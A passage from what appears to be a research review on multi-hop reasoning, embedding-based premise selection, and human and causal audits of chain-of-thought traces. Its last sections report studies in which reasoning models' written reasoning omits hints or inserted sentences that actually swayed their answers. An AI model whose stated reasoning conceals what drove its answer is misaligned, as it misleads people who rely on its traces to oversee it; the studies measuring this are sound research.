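The benefit of reading facts together depended on the training data. On the 2019 version of WorldTree, the system's mean average precision was 57.07%, compared with 55.74% for a cross-encoder that scored each fact separately. On the 2020 version, which has more than twice as many training questions, the gap was much wider, at 58.15% compared with 49.92%. Precision fell by about 10 points when Cartuyvels and colleagues trained the model on separate facts and then used it step by step. Adding earlier facts to the input therefore helps only if the model has learned to use them.

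In a small validation test, the system was less precise than separate scoring on facts three or four hops from the question, where a hop meant a move to a fact in the current neighbourhood. Under a looser definition that counted any shared word as a link, it did better than separate scoring on distant facts. The system also could not remove a bad choice, and Cartuyvels and colleagues suggest adding this ability. During training, they included wrong facts among the chosen ones to teach the model to handle its own mistakes, but this made no significant difference.

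### Adding up the embeddings of premises

A cheaper way to take account of two facts at once would be to add their embeddings. Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, tested whether the sum of two premises' embeddings lies near the embedding of their conclusion. They call this property deductive additivity. For premises *a* and *b* with conclusion *c*, it requires that

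cos(E(*a*) + E(*b*), E(*c*)) > cos(E(*a*) + E(*b*), E(*x*))

for every statement *x* that does not follow from *a* and *b*. E(*a*) is the embedding of *a*.

If the property held, a program could plan a proof by adding the embeddings of each pair of premises and picking the pair whose sum is closest to the goal's embedding. A language model would write a conclusion from that pair, and the program would add it to the premises and search again. Sprague and colleagues allowed up to ten such steps and counted a proof as complete when a separate model judged that one of the conclusions entailed the goal.

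The property held roughly, but not well enough for planning. On EntailmentBank with distractors, OpenAI's GPT-3 embeddings gave an average cosine of 0.93 between a correct pair of premises and its conclusion. Pairs with one correct and one irrelevant premise averaged 0.88, and random pairs averaged 0.79. With 30 statements and one correct pair, there are 56 half-correct pairs, and the planner picks the wrong pair if any of them scores higher than the correct one.

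Some algebra helps to show why half-correct pairs do so well. If **a**, **b** and **g** are the embeddings of the two premises and the goal, each of length 1, then

cos(**a** + **b**, **g**) = (**a** · **g** + **b** · **g**) / √(2 + 2 **a** · **b**)

A premise that closely matches the goal raises the numerator whatever its partner is. Only **a** · **b** compares the premises with each other. It is in the denominator, so similar premises lower the score. If both premises have a similarity of 0.6 to the goal, the pair scores 0.775 when their similarity to each other is 0.2, and 0.693 when it is 0.5. But premises that belong together often share a term, which tends to make them more similar. In the Grey Harbour example, F1 and F2 share Rosa Lind.

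The next table compares GPT-3 embeddings, word overlap and SCSearch, a trained scorer that reads both premises and the goal together. It gives the percentage of proofs completed with each method on EntailmentBank and on Everyday Norms, a set of arguments about whether someone should do something.

| Scorer | EntailmentBank | Everyday Norms |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (BM25) | 43 | 48 |
| GPT-3 embeddings, summed | 49 | 41 |
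| SCSearch | 61 | 86 |

SCSearch had the advantage of being trained on EntailmentBank. Sprague and colleagues also used EntailmentBank data to train extra layers on top of the GPT-3 embeddings, to bring the sums closer to the conclusions, but the result was still 49%.

All the scorers did worse when the target was more than one step away. When the target was the immediate conclusion, GPT-3 embeddings had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.54 for the correct pair, and SCSearch had 0.78. When the target was the final goal, which usually takes several steps to reach, these figures fell to 0.24 and 0.39.

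Sprague and colleagues then used GPT-3.5 to write the examples for a contrast dataset of 140 short deductions, ten for each of 14 kinds of reasoning. For each deduction, the scorer has to rank the correct premises above altered ones. The embeddings did about as well as SCSearch. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank.

| Wrong premises | Word overlap | GPT-3 embeddings | SCSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
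| Negated | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| False | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Wrong quantifier, such as "some" for "all" | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Overall | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

SCSearch's clearest lead was on irrelevant premises, which make up most of the wrong choices in a real proof search. This may be why it completed more proofs even though the overall scores here are nearly equal. In one example, the goal was "The store is closed", and the correct premises were that the store is closed on Sundays and that it is Sunday. GPT-3 embeddings ranked this pair tenth. Their top-ranked pair combined the Sunday rule with a statement about needing groceries.

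The embeddings scored high on negated premises partly because, in many of these examples, neither the correct premises nor the conclusion contained a "not", so adding one to a premise made it a worse match. The high score would otherwise be surprising, since similarity scores are generally thought to be insensitive to the word "not". The embeddings did less well when the reasoning depended on a negation, for example in inferring that it isn't raining from "if it rains, the ground gets wet" and "the ground isn't wet". On deductions of this form, they scored 0.70 and SCSearch scored 0.83.

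### Current models on searches that need reasoning

These experiments used models that are now several years old. Newer embedding models have mostly been tested on a related but simpler task, ranking passages once for each query. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) collects queries whose useful passages may not resemble them, such as an economist's search for a story that illustrates the same theory as a given story.

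BRIGHT has 1,384 queries about science, economics, programming, mathematics and other subjects. For the queries from StackExchange, relevant passages come from pages linked in accepted or highly rated answers, and three annotators had to agree that each passage helps. Annotators also searched Google for unhelpful pages on the same topic and added these as distractors.

The usual score is nDCG@10, which depends on where the relevant passages appear among the top ten results:

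nDCG@10 = (1/*I*) × Σ gain(*r*) / log₂(*r* + 1), summed over ranks *r* = 1 to 10

The gain is zero for an irrelevant passage and higher for more relevant ones. *I* is the same sum for a perfect ranking. If only one passage is relevant and it comes third, the score is 1/log₂ 4 = 0.5, or 50 on the 0–100 scale these papers use.

Su and colleagues found that SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led a ranking of embedding models in May 2024, scored 59.0 on ordinary search tests and 18.3 on BRIGHT. Two years later, the gap is just as wide for general-purpose models. *Reasoning Quality Matters* (2026) reports that Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.1 on ordinary search and 16.3 on BRIGHT. Size helps a little, as the 8-billion-parameter version scored 23.7 on BRIGHT in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026). That was only slightly above the 22.5 of GTE-Qwen2-7B, an older model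 of similar size.

Specialised training makes a much larger difference. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-Embedding-4B further on fewer than 5,000 queries that need reasoning, and its BRIGHT score rose from 18.7 to 30.5. Ordinary training on the same queries, without reinforcement learning, reached 30.1, so most of the improvement came from the kind of query rather than the new training method. The score on LeetCode programming problems, however, fell from 21.2 to 13.8.

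Reasoning about the query before searching can also improve the results. Su and colleagues had language models write a chain of thought about each query and searched with that text, which raised scores by up to 12.2 points. *Learning When to Think* (2026) describes AURA, a retriever that can generate its own reasoning before it embeds the query. AURA scored 34.7, while the best comparison model without reasoning at search time scored 28.9. Free reasoning can therefore help similarity scoring by supplying a better query.

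Rerankers, many of which are cross-encoders, are slower models that reorder the results of a first search. *DecisionRank* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared a range of rerankers on the same 100 candidate passages per query. The paper's own 8-billion-parameter model, which reads all the candidates together, scored 36.9 on BRIGHT and 64.3 on ordinary web searches.

| System | Method | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
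| SFR-Embedding-Mistral (2024) | Bi-encoder, general training | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Bi-encoder, general training | 18.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B, trained further | Bi-encoder, trained on queries that need reasoning | 30.5 |
| AURA | Can generate reasoning before embedding the query | 34.7 |
| DecisionRank-8B | Reads the query and all candidates together | 36.9 |

The scores come from different studies, so they are only roughly comparable. DecisionRank built on an initial search that used queries expanded by GPT-4, and that search alone scored 30.6.

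Reading the query and passage together does not always improve the ranking. Qwen3-Reranker-8B reads them together and scored well on ordinary searches, but on BRIGHT it lowered the first search's score from 30.6 to 27.2, partly because the rerankers received the original queries without GPT-4's reasoning. A reranker can do well without writing out its own reasoning. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) presents a 3-billion-parameter model that outscored a 32-billion-parameter reasoning reranker on BRIGHT after training on the same data without any written reasoning.

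BRIGHT's labels probably make all these systems look worse than they are. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), a language model judged the passages again using a rubric, and Jina Reranker v3's score rose from 24.0 with the original labels to 54.4 with the new judgements. In blind comparisons of pairs of result lists, people tended to side with the new judgements where the two methods disagreed, although these comparisons also covered two other benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also found the opposite fault, that some passages BRIGHT counts as relevant had little to do with the query. The low scores are therefore better evidence of the gap between general and specialised models than of how often a search fails.

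### When a language model writes the queries

Zhao and colleagues built BRIGHT-PRO from 739 of the StackExchange questions to test whether a search finds everything an answer needs. Experts divided each question into an average of 3.7 aspects and found passages for each aspect. A second passage on the same aspect adds less to the score, so a system can't do well by finding many versions of one fact.

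With a single search per question, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 49.5 and BM25 scored 40.3. Zhao and colleagues then gave each search method to an agent, the language model GPT-5-mini, which read the results and wrote a new query for each round. After three rounds on a sample of 175 questions, the scores were almost equal, at 51.8 with the Qwen3 embeddings and 51.5 with BM25. GPT-5 rated the final answers from 1 to 5, and these ratings were also nearly the same (4.10 and 4.12). The best specialised embedding model, BGE-Reasoner-8B, still scored clearly higher in search, at 63.0, but the answers produced with it were only slightly better, at 4.31.

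*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) reports a similar result. An agent did better than a single search with every embedding model tested, and it reduced the gap between weaker and stronger models by 57% on average. Both results fit the theoretical prediction that rewriting the query after each hop should help more than using larger embeddings.

The agents leave some problems unsolved and introduce new ones. Zhao and colleagues describe one run in which twelve rounds of differently worded queries returned 60 passages, only 28 of them distinct, and missed the two most important aspects of the question.

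### Premise selection for Lean

Loose selection is much safer when something checks every later step. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a computer verifies each step. In *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) built a tool that tries to complete Lean proofs automatically, using a library of about 265,000 theorems and definitions.

A bi-encoder embeds the current state of the proof and selects the theorems and definitions with the highest cosine similarity to it. Automatic provers then search for a proof that uses some of them. If an external prover finds one, a program rebuilds it inside Lean, which checks the result. The selector can return dozens of premises at once because the provers search for the combination that works.

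Zhu and colleagues aimed for high recall and paid little attention to precision, because a missing premise can make a proof impossible to find, while an irrelevant one wastes time but can't make Lean accept a false theorem. The largest selector found 72.7% of the needed premises in its top 32 suggestions. Proof states in their data average about 12 relevant premises, so most of the 32 suggestions are irrelevant. A reranker did not improve the results in early tests, probably because the order of the suggestions matters little when the provers receive so many.

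With these suggestions, the tool proved 33.3% of 500 test theorems, compared with 16.9% with no suggested premises and 43.0% with the premises from the human-written proofs. Better selection could therefore raise the share proved by up to about 10 points. The other failures came from the provers, which do not support some forms of reasoning such as induction, or from the translation into their language. Combining the embeddings with MePo, an older selector that does not use a language model, raised the share to 37.6%. This suggests that the two methods find different premises, much as word overlap and embeddings do in SCAR.

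This safety depends on the checker. An ordinary question-answering system has no checker, so if a language model draws a false conclusion from an irrelevant fact, that conclusion can become the answer.

### Signs of failure in a trace

Most failures of selection by similarity leave a visible sign in the trace or the search results:

- **Drift:** each new fact has something in common with the one before it, but the latest facts have no connection to the question. In Grey Harbour, this would be a move from where the film is set to facts about Sudland's history.
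- **Pull of the opening topic:** the facts keep repeating the question's main terms, and the chain doesn't move on to the people or places it has just found. Zhao and colleagues describe an agent that spent all seven rounds on one half of a two-part question about climate data.
- **Missing bridge fact:** two parts of the trace have no fact to connect them, although the connecting fact is in the set. A trace might contain the rule that the store is closed on Sundays and conclude that it is closed, without ever establishing that it is Sunday.
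- **Blindness to negation:** a selected fact has the right subject but contradicts the conclusion drawn from it. A trace with this fault might cite "Tarn is not in Norland" as support for placing Tarn in Norland.
- **Wrong stopping point:** a trace that stops too early gives an intermediate result, such as the town of Tarn when the question asks for a country. One that stops too late goes on adding facts after it has what it needs. One of Zhao and colleagues' agents found the right passage in the second round and searched for four more.
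- **Incomplete fact set:** differently worded queries all fail to find the needed fact, and the system either abstains or guesses. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, an agent searched for thirteen rounds without finding either relevant passage, then wrongly concluded that a piece of software was obsolete. The trace can look the same as one with a missing bridge fact, so the only way to tell them apart is to check whether the fact is in the set.

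## Human checks of where written reasoning goes wrong

Step selection is well suited to preventing made-up facts, but when Chu and colleagues had people label the chains of thought in 2,598 responses, only 42% of the faulty steps stated a fact that the evidence did not support. Most of the others drew bad inferences or overlooked available evidence. Some chains of thought failed even though none of their individual steps was faulty.

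### Valid steps in the wrong direction

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022), an early analysis of this kind, used a program instead of human labellers. It introduced PrOntoQA, the invented deduction problems on which Kazemi and colleagues later tested LAMBADA. One problem states that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, carnivores are mammals, and Fae is a cat. The model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true. Another version uses invented words such as "wumpus", so the model cannot rely on facts about animals from its training.

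All the sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program translated each written step back into logic and checked whether it followed from earlier statements and helped the proof. Saparov and He call a step misleading if its premises belong to the correct proof but its conclusion does not. For example, "Fae is a mammal" is misleading because it follows from the rules but does not help show that Fae is not herbivorous.

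On five-hop problems with invented words, 93.2% of the steps that text-davinci-002 wrote were valid under the strictest definition, and 5.9% were invalid. Failed proofs usually first left the correct path at a misleading step, where the model took an available step without planning where it would lead. This is why the paper's title calls such models greedy. The longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

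The model did much better when the statements were true of the real world, because it could use background knowledge to skip hops. The weakness remained when Saparov and He took a majority vote over several chains, and when they prompted the model with worked examples that recover from wrong turns.

These problems use only one rule of deduction and at most five steps. The finding still matters for step selection because "carnivores are mammals" is one of the supplied statements, so a selector restricted to the fact set could make the same mistake.

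### Reasoning models and unneeded documents

Nobody seems to have repeated this analysis directly on reasoning models. The closest study is *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, in which human annotators labelled 1,080 responses to questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The responses came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models distilled from R1, all now well behind the best models. The annotators compared the documents each trace used with the documents the question required.

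The most persistent error was using too many documents. On four-hop questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used irrelevant documents before or between the required steps in 45% of its responses. An 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model followed exactly the required path on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. The 70-billion-parameter version performed much better.

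Irrelevant documents did more harm early in a trace than after the required steps, similar to what Saparov and He found. But an extra document does not make a trace invalid, so these labels partly measure how well a trace avoids unnecessary documents. DeepSeek-R1 answered very accurately on MuSiQue, although far fewer of its traces matched the required path.

The annotators also marked responses for overthinking, meaning needless detail or repeated checks of the same point. On MuSiQue, the rate ranged from 36.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 61.7% for the smallest distilled model. Many of the wrong answers came with overthinking, and the paper treats it as a cause of failure, but difficult questions could equally well cause both.

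### Right answers without a correct path

Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, checked language models' written reasoning against Freebase, a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between entities. To find Justin Bieber's brother, for example, a correct path goes from Justin Bieber to his father, Jeremy Bieber, and then to Jeremy's other son, Jaxon. The models received no supporting facts and had to answer from memory.

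A program matched each written step to a fact in Freebase with the score

(cosine similarity + match with first entity + match with second entity) / 3

A path counted as correct if every step scored at least 0.7, each step started where the previous one ended, and the path reached the right answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for three of the six models, using ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on two question sets.

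| Model | Complex WebQuestions, answers | Complex WebQuestions, paths | GrailQA, answers | GrailQA, paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36.5 | 25.2 | 16.4 | 2.1 |
| Vicuna 33B | 44.5 | 15.9 | 18.3 | 1.0 |
| ChatGPT | 49.9 | 37.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

Across all six models, the average gap between answer scores and path scores was 15.8 points on Complex WebQuestions and 16.4 on GrailQA. Factual errors were the most common fault. A model can recognize a good path without being able to write one. In a separate test, Vicuna distinguished valid paths from corrupted ones 92.8% of the time, the best result of the six, yet it had the lowest path scores.

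The automatic matching program makes the gap look larger than it is. Two experts checked 100 of ChatGPT's responses on Complex WebQuestions. The program found 83.9% of the correct paths, and 95.4% of the paths it accepted were correct, so it undercounted correct paths by about 12%. Adjusting for this would raise ChatGPT's path score from 37.1 to about 42 and narrow its gap from 12.7 points to about 8. Freebase is also incomplete, so a true step can count as an error.

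Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger. This broadly holds on GrailQA, but on Complex WebQuestions, ChatGPT's gap was slightly smaller than that of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

### Supported steps that do not answer the question

Models that answer from memory may fail because they lack a needed fact. Chu and colleagues ruled this out by keeping only questions that could be answered from the supplied evidence. They then judged each response on two properties.

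A trace is locally sound if the evidence or earlier steps support every substantive step, which is close to Creswell and Shanahan's definition of a valid trace. Global sufficiency has two parts. The trace must be aligned, meaning that it pursues what the question asks, and it must have closure, meaning that its claims establish the submitted answer. If each property is 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, then

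global sufficiency = alignment × closure

Closure takes the claims in the trace as given. A trace built on a made-up fact can therefore be sufficient without being sound.

A response can also give the wrong answer after reasoning correctly. One question was whether *Please Give* or *Moonstruck* had the director who was born first. Qwen3-8B wrote that Norman Jewison directed *Moonstruck* and was born in 1926, that Nicole Holofcener directed *Please Give* and was born in 1960, and that Jewison was born before Holofcener. These steps are all correct and together establish *Moonstruck* as the answer, but the model answered *Please Give*.

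Two of six annotators labelled each response. They judged the steps and the target before seeing the submitted answer, and saw the reference answer only at the end. This order reduced the risk that a wrong answer would influence their view of the reasoning. A seventh person settled disagreements, which occurred on nearly a third of the responses.

The models answered 81.4% of questions correctly, but only 73.7% of responses had a sound and sufficient trace. At least 200 of the 2,114 correct answers therefore had a flawed trace. The table gives the number of responses in each group.

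| | Sufficient | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Every step supported | 1,914 | 145 |
| At least one unsupported step | 371 | 168 |

In 69 of the 145 responses that were sound but not sufficient, the submitted answer differed from the one the trace established, as in the film example. Another 51 pursued the wrong target, and 25 stopped before establishing the answer. Together, these responses include 132 wrong answers, 27% of all the wrong answers in the study.

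Such traces contain few errors that a tool can detect by comparing claims with the evidence, so even RAGAS caught only 11.0% of them. The two checks that don't use the evidence did better. Comparing the question with the trace caught 66.7% of the wrong targets, and comparing the trace with the answer caught 56.5% of the mismatched answers.

In the traces with unsupported steps, annotators found 936 such steps and recorded one main reason for each:

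- 391 stated a fact that the evidence did not support.
- 249 misjudged what the evidence covered, for example by claiming that it was insufficient.
- 196 drew an invalid inference.
- 100 made an error in a calculation, a comparison or the use of a condition.

None of these responses came from a model in reasoning mode, because Chu and colleagues switched off thinking in the two Qwen3 models and the Ministral model has no such mode. A reasoning model that re-checks its work might well detect an answer that contradicts its last step, so the 69 mismatched answers are probably the least representative of current models.

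### Training the links between question, trace and answer

Chu and colleagues also developed E-Closure, a training method to strengthen these links. It starts with a question and a correct response, then creates two variants. Suppose the evidence states that Ada wrote a certain novel and was born in Paris, France, and the question asks for the author's country of birth. The first variant changes Ada's birthplace to Berlin, Germany, so the answer becomes Germany. The second keeps the original evidence but asks for the city of birth, so the answer becomes Paris.

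The model learns to write the right response in all three cases. It also learns to change its preference when the input changes. For each input, the method computes

margin = log P(matching output) − log P(output from the other variant)

where each log probability is an average per token. Training penalizes margins below about 0.5, in both directions. It applies this rule separately to the first step that the new evidence affects, to the whole trace when the question changes, and to the answer when the trace changes.

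GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the training examples and judged the results. The table gives average percentages over the three models and three question sets. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model only on the original correct responses.

| Measure | No further training | Ordinary fine-tuning | E-Closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79.8 | 87.8 | 92.8 |
| Every step supported | 75.5 | 92.6 | 95.2 |
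| Sufficient | 86.8 | 85.5 | 91.5 |
| Supported and sufficient | 70.0 | 81.9 | 89.0 |
| Supported but not sufficient | 5.4 | 10.7 | 6.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the steps much better supported but did not make the traces more sufficient. The effect was strongest on MuSiQue, where questions typically need only 3 of the 20 supplied passages. The share of traces with only supported steps rose from 44% to 83%, while the share that were supported but not sufficient rose from 7% to 26%. Many steps were now accurate but still led in the wrong direction or ended before reaching the answer.

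E-Closure largely avoided this side effect, although it still produced supported but insufficient traces slightly more often than the untrained models did. Its advantage was smaller in a human audit of 90 questions, where people judged 84.4% of its responses both supported and sufficient, compared with 82.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. They also found that the automatic judge had missed 14 of the 35 traces with unsupported steps, so the figures for supported steps are probably too high.

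### Errors over four hops

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of 967 four-hop questions that people reviewed and corrected. Each question comes with its four single-hop questions and their answers, and at least one hop requires mathematics. In one example, the model has to identify who wrote *Candida* (Bernard Shaw) and his country (Ireland), calculate how many three-member committees can be formed from seven people (35), and name the Irish political party founded 35 years before 1968 (Fine Gael). The models choose from four options and receive no supporting documents.

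The last hop was the hardest. With chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered 92–96% of the questions at each of the first three hops, but only 78–80% at the fourth.

To measure how much earlier mistakes contribute to later errors, Gu and colleagues gave models either the correct answers to the earlier hops or the models' own answers. When models answered directly, the error rate at the fourth hop was 28.3% with the correct earlier answers and 33.0% with their own. Earlier mistakes therefore added only 4.7 points. Most of the difficulty was in the fourth question itself, which often combines several earlier results.

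The increase is smaller than it would be if errors simply accumulated. GPT-5.4's direct accuracy on the first three hops was 85–87%, so if errors were independent, about 37% of its chains would contain a mistake before the fourth hop. Many such mistakes evidently do no harm, perhaps partly because the four options help a model recover.

In Omanic, when a model answered all four single-hop questions correctly, it still got only about 60% of the full questions right by answering directly. Chain of thought added 21.9 points. This benefit shrank as the number of wrong single-hop answers rose, and disappeared when three of the four were wrong. Writing out the steps therefore helps a model combine facts it knows, but does not supply facts it lacks. A fixed set of facts could supply them, though Omanic does not test this.

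### Which failures step selection would prevent

The counts in the table below come from Chu and colleagues. The last column is an inference from how step selection works, since nobody ran a selection system on the same questions.

| Failure | How common | Likely effect of step selection |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up fact | 391 of 936 unsupported steps | Prevented, if a program copies the facts by label |
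| Overlooked evidence | 249 of 936 | Not prevented; the selector can miss the fact too |
| Bad inference, comparison or calculation | 296 of 936 | Not prevented, though separate calls may help |
| Valid step in the wrong direction | Usually the first error in failed proofs in Saparov and He | Not prevented without search or a better query |
| Wrong target | 190 responses, 51 of them with only supported steps | Not prevented |
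| Reasoning stops too early | 25 responses with only supported steps | Depends on the stopping rule |
| Answer contradicts the trace | 69 responses with only supported steps | Depends on how the system reads off the answer |

The case for selection is strongest for made-up facts. Creswell and Shanahan's selection systems made up facts in at most 1% of EntailmentBank problems. But if selection had removed every unsupported step from the 2,598 responses and changed nothing else, it would have repaired at most 371 of the 684 flawed responses, because the other 313 were also insufficient. It would probably have repaired fewer, since most of the unsupported steps were not made-up facts.

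Wrong targets are harder to prevent because each fact on the wrong path may be in the fact set, like F4 in the Grey Harbour example. The MuSiQue results after ordinary fine-tuning are consistent with this. That training did not restrict the models to a list, but it made their steps much better supported, and a larger share of the remaining failures were then failures of sufficiency.

The film example shows why the last stage matters. Its trace ends with the conclusion that Jewison was born before Holofcener, which doesn't name a film. A halter like Creswell and Shanahan's, which relies on the latest conclusion, should classify this as insufficient and trigger another step. That step would combine the conclusion with the facts about who directed each film to establish *Moonstruck* as the answer. This repair doesn't require selection, because a separate model could read a free chain of thought,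 without seeing the evidence, and report only the answer that the chain establishes.

Such a strict reader would also miss some of the 28 correct answers that Chu and colleagues found to have insufficient traces.

No comparable human study of selection traces seems to exist. Jansen and colleagues had people judge explanations assembled from WorldTree facts, but these were lists of facts with no written inferences to label. Hong and colleagues' check of FAME's trees is more similar, but it covered only 50 questions.

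## Tests that alter the evidence or the reasoning and watch the answer

A trace can be valid and still have no effect on the answer that follows it. An experimenter can test for this by changing or removing a step, which should change the answer if the answer depends on that step. In the Grey Harbour example, the experimenter could edit the chain of thought to place Tarn in Sudland, then ask for the answer. If the model answers Sudland, it relied on that sentence. If it still answers Norland, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may have settled on Norland before it wrote the sentence, or it may have checked F3 in the prompt and ignored the mistake.

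### Cutting off or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued reasoning from there. The table covers five of the tasks. The first two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the cut or mistake could fall. All figures are percentages.

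| Task | Changed after a cut | Changed after a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44 | 52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26 | 31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12 | 21 | 68 | 71 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 7 | 15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 2 | 7 | 96 | 96 |

The model relied heavily on its reasoning for algebra problems but hardly at all for easy science questions, most of which it could answer without reasoning. It could also rely on reasoning without benefiting much from it. On LogiQA, its answer often changed when the reasoning did, but reasoning improved accuracy by only one point.

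On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, models depended less on their reasoning when they were larger or when the sums were easier. A model seems to rely on written steps mainly when it cannot do the task without them.

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. *LIFT* (2025) gives a finer version of the truncation test, which uses the probability of the answer *a* to question *q*:

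score of step *i* = log P(*a* | *q*, all steps) − log P(*a* | *q*, steps before *i*)

Suppose a model gives Norland a probability of 0.95 after the whole trace, but only 0.40 if the trace stops before the sentence about Tarn's country. That sentence then scores log(0.95/0.40), or about 0.87, even if Norland was already the most likely answer. The score includes the effect of everything after that sentence, so it does not isolate the sentence's own effect.

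### Where reasoning models settle on an answer

Reasoning models often reach their final answer well before they stop writing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three such models answer after every sentence of their reasoning on mathematics, logic and science problems. The analysis covered only cases where the reasoning had clearly helped. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13–23% of the reasoning for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

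Scalena and colleagues then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

They conclude that the later text has little or no influence on the answer, but the test was biased towards that conclusion. When they corrupted the early part, they also removed the rest of the trace, so the model could not correct the numbers later. Corrupting half of the numbers in the later text changed 28% of the answers, so that text had some influence.

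*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) describes a further problem with corruption tests. Many worked solutions end with a line stating the answer, so corrupting the end of a solution also corrupts that line. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a small model, corrupting the last third of solutions to school arithmetic problems lowered accuracy by 76 points. After Garcia removed the answer line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. When correct reasoning ended with a wrong answer line, models with about 7 billion parameters nearly always got the problem wrong, while a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. Garcia recommends first checking how often a model can answer from the question alone, because no test of the reasoning is very informative if it usually can.

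These tests can also miss steps that matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that altering or removing a single step rarely made a difference, and attributes this to the model's ability to recover the answer from other steps.

Altering a reasoning step affects the answer more in multi-hop deduction. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) replaced one step in each trace with text of the same length from another problem. For the class of steps being tested, this changed overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, but accuracy on PrOntoQA's invented deduction problems fell by 8.8 points. The paper's explanation is that the steps in those problems depend closely on one another.

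### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Another kind of test adds a hint to the prompt that points to a particular answer. The experimenter then counts how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces this design to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that features such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert could sway a model without appearing in its chain of thought.

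Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025, using six types of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces mentioned the hints that had influenced the model 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete.

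Young then tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 498 questions. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. The exact figures are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model's answer may depend on its reasoning even when its output does not acknowledge this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as one about avoiding Lincoln as an answer. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models' outputs seldom disclosed them. Qwen3-235B's outputs disclosed even the most blatant insertions only 17.9% of the time.

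### Incomplete reasoning that still matters

Researchers disagree about what these results imply. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that written reasoning often misrepresents the computation behind an answer and is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace is incomplete if it omits a hint, but the steps it contains may still drive the answer.

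To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint could affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the model's reasoning about it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with a hint and *c*ₕ the reasoning that follows from it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, then on average over the questions

direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

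The direct effect is the change in *p* when the hint is added but the old reasoning is kept. The indirect effect is the change in *p* when the question stays the same but the old reasoning is replaced with what the model wrote after seeing the hint. If *p* rises from 0.10 to 0.35 in the first case and to 0.40 in the second, the direct effect is 0.25 and the indirect effect is 0.30.

Zaman and Srivastava ran this test on three sets of multi-hop questions with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using only reasoning traces that did not mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and question set, so part of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Results for larger models were mixed, and with some hints, the reasoning of Qwen3-32B made the hinted answer less likely.

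The language model used to judge whether a trace mentioned the hint was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated two of their other tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

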